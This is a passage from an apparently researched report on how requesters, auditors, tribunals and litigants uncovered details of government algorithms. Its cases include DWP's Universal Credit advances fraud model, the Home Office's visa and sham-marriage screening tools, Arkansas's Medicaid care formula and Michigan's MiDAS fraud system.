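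Most requesters learned what to ask for from official reports. DWP's accounts for 2017–18 mentioned "cutting-edge artificial intelligence", which prompted many of the early requests. In July 2022, four people asked about the model or its fairness analysis within eight days of the NAO report, the first of them the next day. A year later, the auditors mentioned four new models, and five more requests about DWP's models, reviews and use of data arrived between 12 July and 7 August. A single paragraph by an auditor could thus give requesters a name to use, as Geiger's questions to press offices do.

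Currie and Spring acknowledge that their sample comes from a single website. It leaves out requests sent by email or through a lawyer, and those that did not match the search terms. The 51 requests therefore show how DWP treats people who ask in public, but seven out of 51 is not the general success rate for requests to DWP. Experienced requesters may do better elsewhere, or may work privately to avoid alerting competitors.

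### Hurfurt's appeal

In a request separate from the 51, Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch asked DWP on 5 April 2022 for its current data protection impact assessments on profiling, machine learning and artificial intelligence in IRIS. DWP replied a month later that it held the assessments but would not release them because they would show fraudsters how its systems worked. An internal review reached the same conclusion.

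Hurfurt complained to the ICO, and a caseworker visited the department to read the documents and discuss how to redact them. On 20 February 2023 DWP sent him redacted versions of five assessments. Three weeks later the ICO ruled that DWP could withhold the rest, although the department had missed the legal deadline. DWP later cited this ruling when it redacted one of the same assessments for another requester.

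Hurfurt appealed and represented himself at a two-day hearing in May 2024. The tribunal questioned DWP's witnesses about the withheld passages in private, without him. On the second morning, the department's lawyer said DWP had reconsidered and would release more about the risks to people's data. Hurfurt received DWP's ratings of these risks from all five documents, and additional text from three. By then DWP had released most of the assessment that covers the advances model.

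In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal. The decision did not come until 3 March 2026, partly because the judge had been ill for a long time.

### How the tribunal decided

The panel applied a three-step test from an earlier case, *Hogan v Information Commissioner*, which the Court of Appeal has since approved. The steps match the three questions in the ICO's guidance. The protected interest was the prevention or detection of crime, and any harm to it from disclosure had to be "real, actual and of substance". Disclosure "would be likely to" cause harm if there is a real and significant risk of it, and "would" cause harm if the harm is more probable than not. Because section 31 is subject to a public interest test, the panel then had to weigh the public interest as well.

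DWP's evidence on harm was not especially strong. It gave the panel press releases about two gangs, one of which had claimed £53.9 million by repeatedly submitting fake documents until DWP paid. Nothing suggested that either gang had used inside knowledge of how the department processed data. A DWP witness could not say whether criminals had ever exploited non-public information about its systems. The panel did not give significant weight to the department's opinion.

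The panel also criticised DWP for using the documents as general risk assessments, which is not their purpose, and for failing to separate risks to its computer systems from risks to the people whose data it held. The panel thought that much of the content should not have been there, and it found the department's public privacy policy confusing.

DWP won anyway, because the panel accepted that criminals adapt to what they know, just as thieves avoid streets with cameras. It reasoned that even harmless details, such as a team's name or the date of an assessment, could help fraudsters who combined them with other information. In assessing the public interest, the panel weighed the billions that the benefits system loses to fraud and the danger to claimants if criminals got their data against the need for scrutiny of machine learning, which DWP's poor privacy policy made more pressing. But it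 noted that the ICO and the NAO already oversee the department, that staff check the cases the software flags, and that most of the withheld text had nothing to do with bias. Releasing that text would therefore have told the public little about Hurfurt's concerns.

This last point is strong because the panel had read the full documents, but two parts of its reasoning are less convincing. The panel said the irrelevant material was so mixed up with the rest that separating them would leave something meaningless, which means DWP benefited from writing the assessments badly. The panel also said DWP did not process data "with reference to protected characteristics" (those covered by equality law, such as age, sex and race). But DUO's formula did not use ethnicity either, and it still selected far more students with a migration background.

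The panel also had to weigh the public interest as it stood on 5 May 2022, when DWP first refused the request, so it disregarded the department's later promise to MPs to publish more. For the same reason, the disparities that DWP found in 2024 could not have helped Hurfurt, although they were public by the time the panel decided. A new request for the same passages would be judged on current facts, and the panel stressed that its ruling set no precedent.

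### Lotz and the cost limit

Another requester, a Mr Lotz, won his appeal but got no information as a result. In October 2024 he had asked how DWP decided when to move each claimant from the older benefits to Universal Credit, which involved a different algorithm unrelated to fraud. DWP pointed him to published material, then sent some further information, and the ICO concluded in May 2025 that DWP held no more.

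Lotz argued that this was implausible, since somebody must have written the rules for choosing people. In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal put detailed questions to DWP, and the department found that three of its teams held relevant information, in several systems and more than 100 work records. The panel overturned the ICO's finding.

But the cost limit still applied, and for a central department that is £600, or 24 hours of work. DWP had already spent 26.5 hours on the panel's questions and estimated that extracting the code would take another 70, for a total of about £2,400. Lotz thought the estimate was inflated, but the panel held that even a fraction of the 70 hours would exceed the limit. It took him 21 months to establish that the information existed.

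The cost limit is harder to get around than the crime exemption because it involves no public-interest test. In April 2026 the ICO upheld DWP's use of the limit to refuse another person's request about its algorithms (*Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2026). The obvious way to stay under the limit is to ask for a single named document, but that works only if officials have written the rules down in one.

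### What the fairness analyses measured

DWP tested the advances model for bias before launching it. According to the NAO's 2023 report, the test found some evidence of bias towards older claimants. The auditors said this was because fraudsters tend to say they are over 25, which entitles them to more money.

According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the 11-page analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in how often the model flagged people and in how often staff then declined their requests. DWP had not looked at race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. It blacked out the details, so outsiders could not tell which age groups fared worse or whether the model disadvantaged or favoured disabled people.

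The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published the full figures in July 2025 in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with a reference group on the share of requests the model flagged as high risk and the share of those flags that were correct, meaning an employee declined the request. A ratio of 2 means the share is twice as high as in the reference group. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

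| Group | Reference group | Flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

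The striking figure of 49 for the oldest group covers only 0.1 per cent of requests, since few people over 65 can claim Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling, because the model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were much less likely to be correct.

DWP considers a result good if both ratios differ from 1 in the same direction. By that standard, it was satisfied with the results for couples and people reporting an illness, but not with those for older age groups and non-UK nationals. The standard is too lenient, because the model flagged couples nearly as often as single claimants, but the flags on couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. The model made the same kind of mistake with older people.

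DWP did not publish how many innocent people in each group the model flagged, but its ratios set a minimum. Suppose that a share *p* of the flags in the reference group are correct, that the model flags another group *r* times as often, and that its flags on that group are *c* times as likely to be correct. The chance that the model wrongly flags someone in the second group, relative to the first, is then

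*r* × (1 − *c* × *p*) / (1 − *p*)

When *c* is below 1, this is always more than *r*. Non-UK nationals were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have the model flag a request that staff went on to approve. For people aged 55 to 65, the figure would be about 3.1 if one in five flags on the reference group was correct. This is the burden that Amsterdam tried to equalise, and it remains even though flags on UK and non-UK nationals were equally accurate.

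### What they could not measure

Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP could test. Claimants can choose to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, but the department uses the answers only if at least 70 per cent of the group has given them. Too few of the people the model flagged had done so. DWP therefore does not know whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, and Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have made its systems "untestable for discrimination".

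DWP used illness, couple status and nationality to understand the model better, but warned that these attributes could not stand in for disability, marriage or any other protected characteristic. The warning is reasonable for illness and couple status but odd for nationality, because the Equality Act's definition of race, a protected characteristic, includes nationality.

Another weakness is that "correct" means only that an employee declined the request. If staff are more suspicious of some groups, their decisions will make the model's flags on those groups look more accurate than they are. Hiding the model's choices from staff does not prevent this.

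The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also looked into the model. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 after DWP showed it some classified information (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). DWP had assured the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and the IMA concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage. But other details can still stand in for nationality when a model leaves it out, and DWP's own figures show that the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The published account does not explain how the IMA reconciled its conclusion with those figures.

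### The department's defence and the savings

DWP maintains that there are "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it is reasonable to keep using the model. It argues that a person always makes the decision and that a wrongly flagged claimant typically waits only one extra day. Asking everyone for evidence instead would delay all claimants. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

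Its other argument is that the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random sample. DWP writes that this sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that DWP samples the same percentage of each. It cannot mean that half the sample is high-risk, because that half would have the same fraud rate as the flagged requests, and the model could then be at most twice as good as the sample.

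A model that is 2.9 times better than chance can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Official statistics put fraud and error in advances at no more than £60 million in 2024–25, or 7.5 per cent of the money paid. If a random sample contained fraud at that rate, about 22 per cent of the model's flags would be correct, and the rest would fall on people who had not committed fraud. This is a rough estimate, since the statistics measure money and not requests.

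Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's top official, told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. That is around 2,300 rejections a year, equivalent to fewer than 0.2 per cent of the advances DWP pays. The NAO estimates the saving at £4.4 million. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost, so it is unclear whether it has paid for itself.

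The savings weaken DWP's case that the scale of fraud justifies the model. Annual losses on advances had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, before the model went live, and Schofield himself credited other controls with preventing much more fraud. The £5 million in savings excludes any fraud the model deterred, but a secret model is unlikely to deter much. Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, told Trendall that the figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

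### Seventeen withheld fields

DWP published the model's register entry on 16 December 2025, more than three and a half years after the model went live. It withheld 17 fields, citing section 31 for each. These include how often DWP uses the model, the size of the training data, how officials collected and cleaned that data, and the model's name and version, although the page is headed "Universal Credit Advances Model". The entry describes the model's inputs only as "claim characteristics".

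Keeping the frequency-of-use field secret protects little, because Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* cites internal documents that put the number of claims the model scores at almost a million a year. The group also complains that DWP now withholds information it once disclosed. Selman points out that people can appeal against a refused information request but not against a gap in the register. Anyone who wants the missing fields would have to file a request and perhaps follow Hurfurt's route through the ICO and the tribunal.

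Outsiders have reached the first level of the disclosure scale, a small part of the second and, unusually, a good part of the third. They have no copy of the model, and there is no sign that any claimant has obtained their own score.

### What auditors and MPs contributed

The NAO could inspect DWP's work without making an information request, and its reports disclosed the pre-launch fairness test and the four new models. The NAO did not publish the test itself, and DWP refused a request for it.

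The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending using the NAO's reports, kept pressing for publication. In November 2022 it warned that DWP's secrecy about data analytics could erode trust in the benefits system. A year later it recommended that the department consider whether machine learning delayed or reduced legitimate claims, and for whom. In 2025 it criticised DWP again for not giving parliament its 2024 assessment. The department published its new assessment that July and told the committee the next day, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions* (2025) records. Campaigners had also asked for publication, so the committee does not deserve all the credit. But DWP first gave a figure for the savings, which requesters had been asking about since 2022, in a letter to the committee.

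An MP who asks the wrong question may get no figures. In October 2026 Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and the rates for each protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. This is true in the department's terms, because the advances model refers requests to staff for a check before payment, not to fraud investigators. But DWP calls the model a "fraud prevention control" in its fairness assessment, and treats any request that staff decline as fraudulent.

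DWP's next model may affect people who already receive Universal Credit. In November 2026 the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff still making all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These Targeted Case Reviews require claimants to send in documents, and Big Brother Watch expects them to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade. In 2023 DWP told a requester that the reviews used automation but no machine learning.

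## UK visa and immigration tools, where requests led to lawsuits

The Department for Work and Pensions withheld the core of its fraud documents from Jake Hurfurt, arguing that criminals would learn from them. The Home Office has made much the same argument about its immigration software. But campaigners had evidence that two Home Office tools treated some nationalities worse than others, which gave them grounds for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully.

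### The visa streaming tool

The Home Office used to sort visa applications with a "streaming tool" that rated each one green, amber or red by risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, wrote in *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) that the tool dated from 2015. Foxglove, the legal non-profit that represented the charity, wrote in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* that the tool had processed every application for years.

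According to Relocate Magazine, the Home Office's lawyers admitted during the lawsuit that the department kept a confidential list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants from those countries automatically got a red rating. An official still decided each case, but JCWI's barristers at Monckton Chambers (2020) argued that the tool promoted confirmation bias, meaning that an official who opens a file marked red expects to find a reason to refuse it.

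UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) also describes a feedback problem. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally eligible, and officials would refuse 10 per cent of each group if they treated them alike. One country is on the list, so its applicants get more scrutiny and officials refuse 20 per cent of them. If the Home Office then uses refusal rates to update the list, the listed country looks twice as risky as the other and stays on it. The size of this effect in practice is unknown.

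The government's borders inspector had described the tool in a 2017 report, but it attracted little attention until October 2019, when Foxglove and JCWI were raising money for a legal challenge. ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims* reported that the Home Office had declined to explain how the software worked, citing the exemption for immigration controls. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), of the Public Law Project, said information requests and anecdotal evidence had made the challenge possible, but called these methods piecemeal and time-consuming.

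In June 2020 JCWI asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful and to suspend it until the Home Office had reviewed it (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). On 3 August, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool that Friday, "pending a redesign". The deadline for the redesign was 30 October (Statewatch, 2020). Until then, HuffPost UK reported, officials would sort most applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel, and ignore nationality. The Home Office also promised to assess how the new system would affect equality and data protection, and to disclose the assessments.

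The Home Office had used the tool for about five years and stopped two months after the claim. Outsiders had reached the second level of disclosure. They knew the tool's purpose and one decisive input, but not which countries were on the list.

### What the withdrawal left undecided

Monckton Chambers called the case the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system, but Dutch judges had struck down a law in a reasoned judgment on SyRI six months earlier. No British judge ruled on the visa tool, and the government's lawyers wrote in a letter quoted by The Next Web that the redesign did not mean the Home Office accepted the allegations.

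It therefore remains unclear whether the tool was unlawful. British law allows the Home Office to treat people differently by nationality if a minister has authorised it, so a judge would have had to decide whether such an authorisation covered an automatic red rating based on a secret list.

A judgment might also have settled how much of such a tool the government must reveal. Maxwell and Tomlinson describe two earlier cases in which judges required extensive disclosure. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that the body that assesses drugs for the health service acted unfairly when it refused to give a drug company a fully working copy of its cost model. In 2018 the High Court found it "untenable" that the Legal Aid Agency had kept secret the calculator it used to set a defence lawyer's fee. A working copy is the fourth level of disclosure, well beyond anything requesters have obtained from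 the Home Office. The visa case could have shown whether people sorted into risk groups by software have a similar right.

Settling made sense for JCWI because it had asked the court to stop the tool, and the Home Office stopped using it. Past applicants gained less, since the Home Office does not appear to have reopened any visa refusals from the tool's five years in use. By contrast, after a Dutch court ruled for one student, DUO agreed to reverse its decisions against thousands of others.

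### The tool that flags sham marriages

Registrars must refer a couple to the Home Office if either partner is subject to immigration control. The department has screened these referrals with an automated system since March 2015 and introduced a machine-learning version in April 2019, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). The software rates each couple green, meaning no investigation, or red. Couples under investigation must provide more information and often have to attend an interview and accept home visits. The charity Public Law Project told parliament in its *Written evidence (NTL0046)* that couples who refuse are not allowed to marry.

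The Public Law Project asked about the tool on 27 November 2020. Within three weeks, the Home Office confirmed that it used a "triage model" and released its equality impact assessment with most of the criteria blacked out. Public Law Project (2021) made this public in February 2021, almost six years after the first automated version and 22 months after the machine-learning one. A second request went to internal review, which took nearly eight months. According to Legal Action Group, a legal publisher, the reply showed that the tool was a random forest and that bias in its training data was a continuing concern. A random forest combines the results of a set of decision trees, each built from a random part of the past cases.

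The model used eight criteria, and three are public: the couple's age difference, the number of journeys they had made together, and unusual behaviour that the registrar noticed. The Home Office says nationality was not one of the eight, but the assessment included a graph of results by nationality. Joe Tomlinson, a law professor and former research director of the charity, described the graph in evidence to the First-tier Tribunal.

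| Nationality of one partner | Couples rated red | Couples screened |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 20–25% | Fewer than 500 |
| Greek | 20–25% | Fewer than 500 |
| Romanian | 20–25% | More than about 1,250 |
| Albanian | 20–25% | More than about 1,250 |
| Pakistani | About 15% | More than about 1,250 |
| Indian | About 10% | More than about 1,250 |

In a group of 1,250 couples, chance would seldom move a rate of 20 per cent by more than about two points, so it cannot explain the gap between the larger groups. But without each group's investigation results, the figures do not show whether the red ratings were justified. Tomlinson also compared the ratings with each nationality's share of migrants in the UK. This is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledged, because the migrant population differs from the people who give notice to marry.

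Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, explained to the tribunal how a model that does not use nationality could still be biased. As in Rotterdam, investigators may have found more violations among people they checked more closely, such as couples with a large age gap. Even with accurate records, the model could be biased against a small group if large age gaps were common in that group's genuine marriages but rare in the majority's.

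Figures obtained by openDemocracy suggest that most investigations find no sham marriage. Registrars referred 107,432 couples to the Home Office between 2016 and 2022. The Home Office cleared about 92,000 of them within the normal 28-day wait and made about 15,000 wait longer. It found 1,319 sham marriages, about 9 per cent of the longer cases if they all came from that group. The period begins three years before the machine-learning model was introduced, so these figures are not a test of the model.

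### The tribunal's refusal

The Public Law Project appealed to obtain the five withheld criteria, but not their weights. After a hearing in January 2023, the tribunal dismissed the appeal, reasoning that people who knew the criteria could adapt their behaviour or their answers to questions. It added that the Home Office was best placed to judge the harm. The panel in Hurfurt's case, by contrast, gave the department's own opinion no significant weight.

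The marriage panel accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but thought that disclosing the criteria would not help anyone understand it. It suggested other remedies, including judicial review and people's right to learn the logic behind automated decisions about them. That right applies most clearly to solely automated decisions, so the suggestion is hard to reconcile with the panel's remark, shortly afterwards, that this process was not solely automated. Couples also need to know that software was involved before they can use such remedies, and according to the charity the Home Office does not tell them.

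The panel also refused to order the release of the figures behind the graph. Because the charity had asked for the impact assessment, the panel held that the charity would need to make a new request for the data. Asking for named documents helped people who requested records from DWP, but here it limited what the charity could get.

### What the threat of a lawsuit added

On 16 February 2023 the Public Law Project sent the Home Office a pre-action letter, the formal warning that normally precedes a judicial review. The charity argued that the tool indirectly discriminated by nationality and that the Home Office had neglected its equality duty and broken data protection rules on transparency. It also suspected that officials did not check every red rating, in which case decisions that the law reserves for the Home Secretary were being automated.

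The correspondence revealed two facts that more than two years of requests had not. The model now used six criteria instead of eight, and since "at least the end of 2021" an official had been required to review every red rating before an investigation. The Home Office had good reason to disclose the review requirement, because it answered one of the charity's strongest arguments, at least for later couples. An agency can refuse an information request without defending its software, but if it faces a lawsuit it has to explain why the software is lawful. It has less reason to volunteer facts that would hurt its case, and the charity did not learn which criteria the Home Office had dropped, or when. In court, the duty of candour might have forced the department to disclose more.

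There appears to have been no judgment in either a judicial review or the charity's planned further appeal over the criteria. In May 2026 a minister praised the marriage referral scheme in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sham Marriage* (2026), and campaigners still listed the red and green ratings as in use that October. Because the visa case ended without a ruling, the charity had no judgment on a similar tool to cite.

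### IPIC, which recommends enforcement action

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is software that picks out migrants and recommends them for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained its first documents about IPIC after a year of information requests, as it recounts in *Automating the hostile environment*. The Home Office had apparently been using the software since 2019 or 2020.

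The documents included training manuals and impact assessments, partly blacked out. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that IPIC's data included ethnicity, health markers, biometrics and criminal convictions. According to the manuals, officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but can accept one by clicking a button. This makes it easier for a busy official to agree, although the manuals do not show how often officials disagree. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules and that a human remains responsible for each decision.

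The rules themselves stayed secret. In October 2023 a requester asked for the data protection assessment and other information on IPIC's "Business Rules", and the Home Office eventually replied with parts redacted. ICO (2024) upheld the redactions under the exemption for immigration controls, nearly 13 months after the request. The ICO reasoned that it had already let the department withhold the marriage criteria and that sorting immigration cases was broadly similar. The comparison is loose, because a couple who knew the criteria could take more trips together before a wedding, but a migrant cannot change an old conviction. Some of IPIC's rules may well depend on things people can change, but the similarity between the two systems is not evidence of that.

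On 18 August 2025 Privacy International turned to data protection law and complained to the ICO, as described in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The complaint also covers a second tool, used in reviews of electronic monitoring. The ICO could ban the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly, and had upheld the group's earlier complaint about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers. A complaint costs less than a lawsuit, and the regulator can demand the unredacted rules. The ICO does not appear to have issued a decision.

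### Refusals on national-security grounds

In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a broader study of AI at the border and in immigration casework. The study draws on interviews, published research and documents from information requests. In its announcement, *New report* (2026), the group complains of "near total secrecy" and says officials routinely cite national security to refuse requests or black out documents. It also says that in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings.

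The national-security exemption is harder to challenge than the one for crime and immigration controls, because a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive proof that national security requires the exemption. A tribunal can overturn the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for it. "Routinely" may be too strong for casework tools, since the disputes over the marriage tool and IPIC were about the crime and immigration exemption. The complaint seems more plausible for border surveillance and for Cerberus, a programme meant to detect unknown threats.

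The group had more success with two generative AI tools for asylum cases, one that summarises interviews and one that searches policy documents. It investigated them for six months with the help of two MPs. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tools and that its experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. Spot checks of the summaries found higher error rates than the pilot did.

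The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It said it monitors the tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The Home Office's reply answers the worry that software decides asylum claims, but not the complaint that applicants never learn of the tools and so cannot correct a faulty summary. The borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not said whether these tools will be included.

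## Arkansas and Michigan, where lawsuits exposed the software

The threat of a lawsuit made the Home Office disclose two facts about its marriage tool that it had not disclosed in response to information requests. In the US, a lawsuit that goes ahead can reveal much more, because discovery forces the agency to open its files. Lawyers in Arkansas and Idaho used lawsuits to find out why software had cut disabled people's care. In Michigan, lawyers won money for people whom software had wrongly accused of fraud, but the agency itself counted the errors, under pressure from a congressman.

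### How Arkansans learned about the formula

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, pays carers to visit disabled and elderly people who might otherwise need a nursing home. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person got. In January 2016 the state began using a formula, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

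Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week, the maximum. That year an assessor asked her the usual questions, entered the answers into a computer and told her she would now get 32. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, writes that neither Dobbs nor the assessor seemed to understand why. Hundreds of other people complained of unexplained cuts. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme lost hours, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by Kevin De Liban, then a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas. State officials said that many people had gained hours, but recipients complained that the state could not produce figures for either group.

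De Liban first heard of the change from Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy whose mother was his paid carer. The nurses who did the assessments told people that the computer had made the decision. In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court for Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who had advanced dementia and heart failure. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid files lawsuit against DHS* (2016) describes both plaintiffs. The lawyers knew the state had a new computer system but learned of the formula only after suing.

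The formula had been in use for about four months by then. DUO's formula stayed hidden far longer, partly because students who got a home visit could not tell that others hadn't been visited. In Arkansas, everyone who lost hours could compare their new hours with their old ones.

### How the formula sorted people

The formula came from interRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. Nearly half of US states use its assessment tools. Assessors went through a long questionnaire, but only about 60 of the answers affected a person's hours. The software scored these answers and used them in a flowchart that assigned each person to one of several groups. Everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

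A small difference in a person's answers could therefore greatly change their hours. Suppose one group gets 28 hours a week and the next gets 20. A person who falls one point short of the higher group gets eight fewer hours a week, or about 35 fewer a month. Lecher reports that some people lost dozens of hours a month by scoring three instead of four on any of a handful of questions.

The formula set only how much care each group got relative to the others, so one group might get two or three times as much as another. The state decided the actual number of hours. Part of the cut was therefore a budget decision that correcting the formula would not have reversed.

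De Liban kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". One assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems, because the client was an amputee. He also said that catching pneumonia could move a person into a group with fewer hours. Brant Fries, the president of interRAI, denied this and said the formula accounted for such cases.

### The errors that came out in court

Fries testified in the federal case. De Liban asked whether he could work out a person's group from their answers, and Fries did so for Jacobs. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore her hours.

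The Center for Information Management, the vendor that ran the software, had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. The Markup (2020) also reports that the mistake came out during the litigation. Fries later told the state that the omission had hurt about 19 per cent of beneficiaries. He refused to call it an error because New York used the same version, but his report called the other version a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. Either version may be defensible, but Arkansas seems to have ended up with this one by accident.

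The second mistake is undisputed. The vendor coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few, and its president accepted the blame. The mistake seems to have come to light after the state had lost the federal case and brought the formula back. In internal emails, officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to compensation. One replied that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

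Appeals did little to correct mistakes like these. At one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued that the state had not followed its own procedures. Claimants had no way to know that the software ignored diabetes, and the officials who heard the appeals did not know either. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that a successful appeal leaves the formula unchanged for everyone else.

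Legal Aid obtained the model itself, which fills about 20 printed pages and is the fourth level of disclosure. For Jacobs, it also obtained the fifth level, her own result.

### The rulings and the replacement

The state lost the federal case in 2016 because it had not given people adequate notice of the cuts. It began sending them lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, then resumed using the formula.

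In January 2017 seven people sued in a state court, alleging that the formula had cut care hours by an average of 43 per cent and that the department had not properly told the public about the formula when adopting the rule that allowed it. The judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily protected the seven plaintiffs. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order and held that they did not have to go through the state's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. State legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state later adopted a new rule, and the Supreme Court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in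 April 2019 (Womack (2019), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

These rulings were about the state's duty to give notice, not the formula's accuracy. A state that loses on such grounds can give proper notice and still cut care. From 2019 Arkansas used a simpler algorithmic system, which classified 30 per cent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. De Liban writes that many lost their care before they could appeal, although Legal Aid had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Three of them sued and settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal costs. The state also had to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 members, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

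### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched to a $52 million system called MiDAS. Until August 2015, MiDAS could find a person guilty of fraud and impose the penalty by itself. It also reviewed old cases, some from 2007, according to Government Technology.

People had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds.

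Many findings rested on a crude calculation in which the agency took the wages employers reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging would give her about $460 a week for the whole quarter. She would appear to have hidden wages while on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

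### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known error rate, 93 per cent, comes from a first review in late 2016, when the agency re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 20,965. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied the figure to the state's fraud findings in general, but the agency's review covered only 42 per cent of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged.

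The agency completed a fuller review in August 2017. The figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, its parent body, and MIRS News.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer had started the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The last row gives the best overall estimate. It covers 49,910 people who had not appealed, and 43,928 reversed findings. The first batch was probably not typical, since the reversal rate for the computer's own findings fell from 93 to 85 per cent when the agency reviewed more of them.

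Some people whose findings were reversed may have cheated. The agency reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to do so. But the agency had punished people without the evidence it needed. Investigators were not much of a safeguard, since the agency later reversed almost half of their findings.

### Who found which part

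Claimants and their lawyers saw the harm first. In 2015, about two years after MiDAS began running, several claimants filed *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position). Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, also helped expose the false findings, and in 2019 the governor put him in charge of the agency, according to Bridge Michigan.

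In early 2016 the state's auditor general reported that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings people appealed had held up, and that many people had never received a notice (Michigan Public, 2016). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure could not show how many of the other findings were wrong. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, used the auditor's work to demand a review of every case. Reporters spread the results, and Government Technology quoted a 2014 report by the firm CSG. That report had found that old cases made up a third of the agency's workload and were harder to handle because of converted data.

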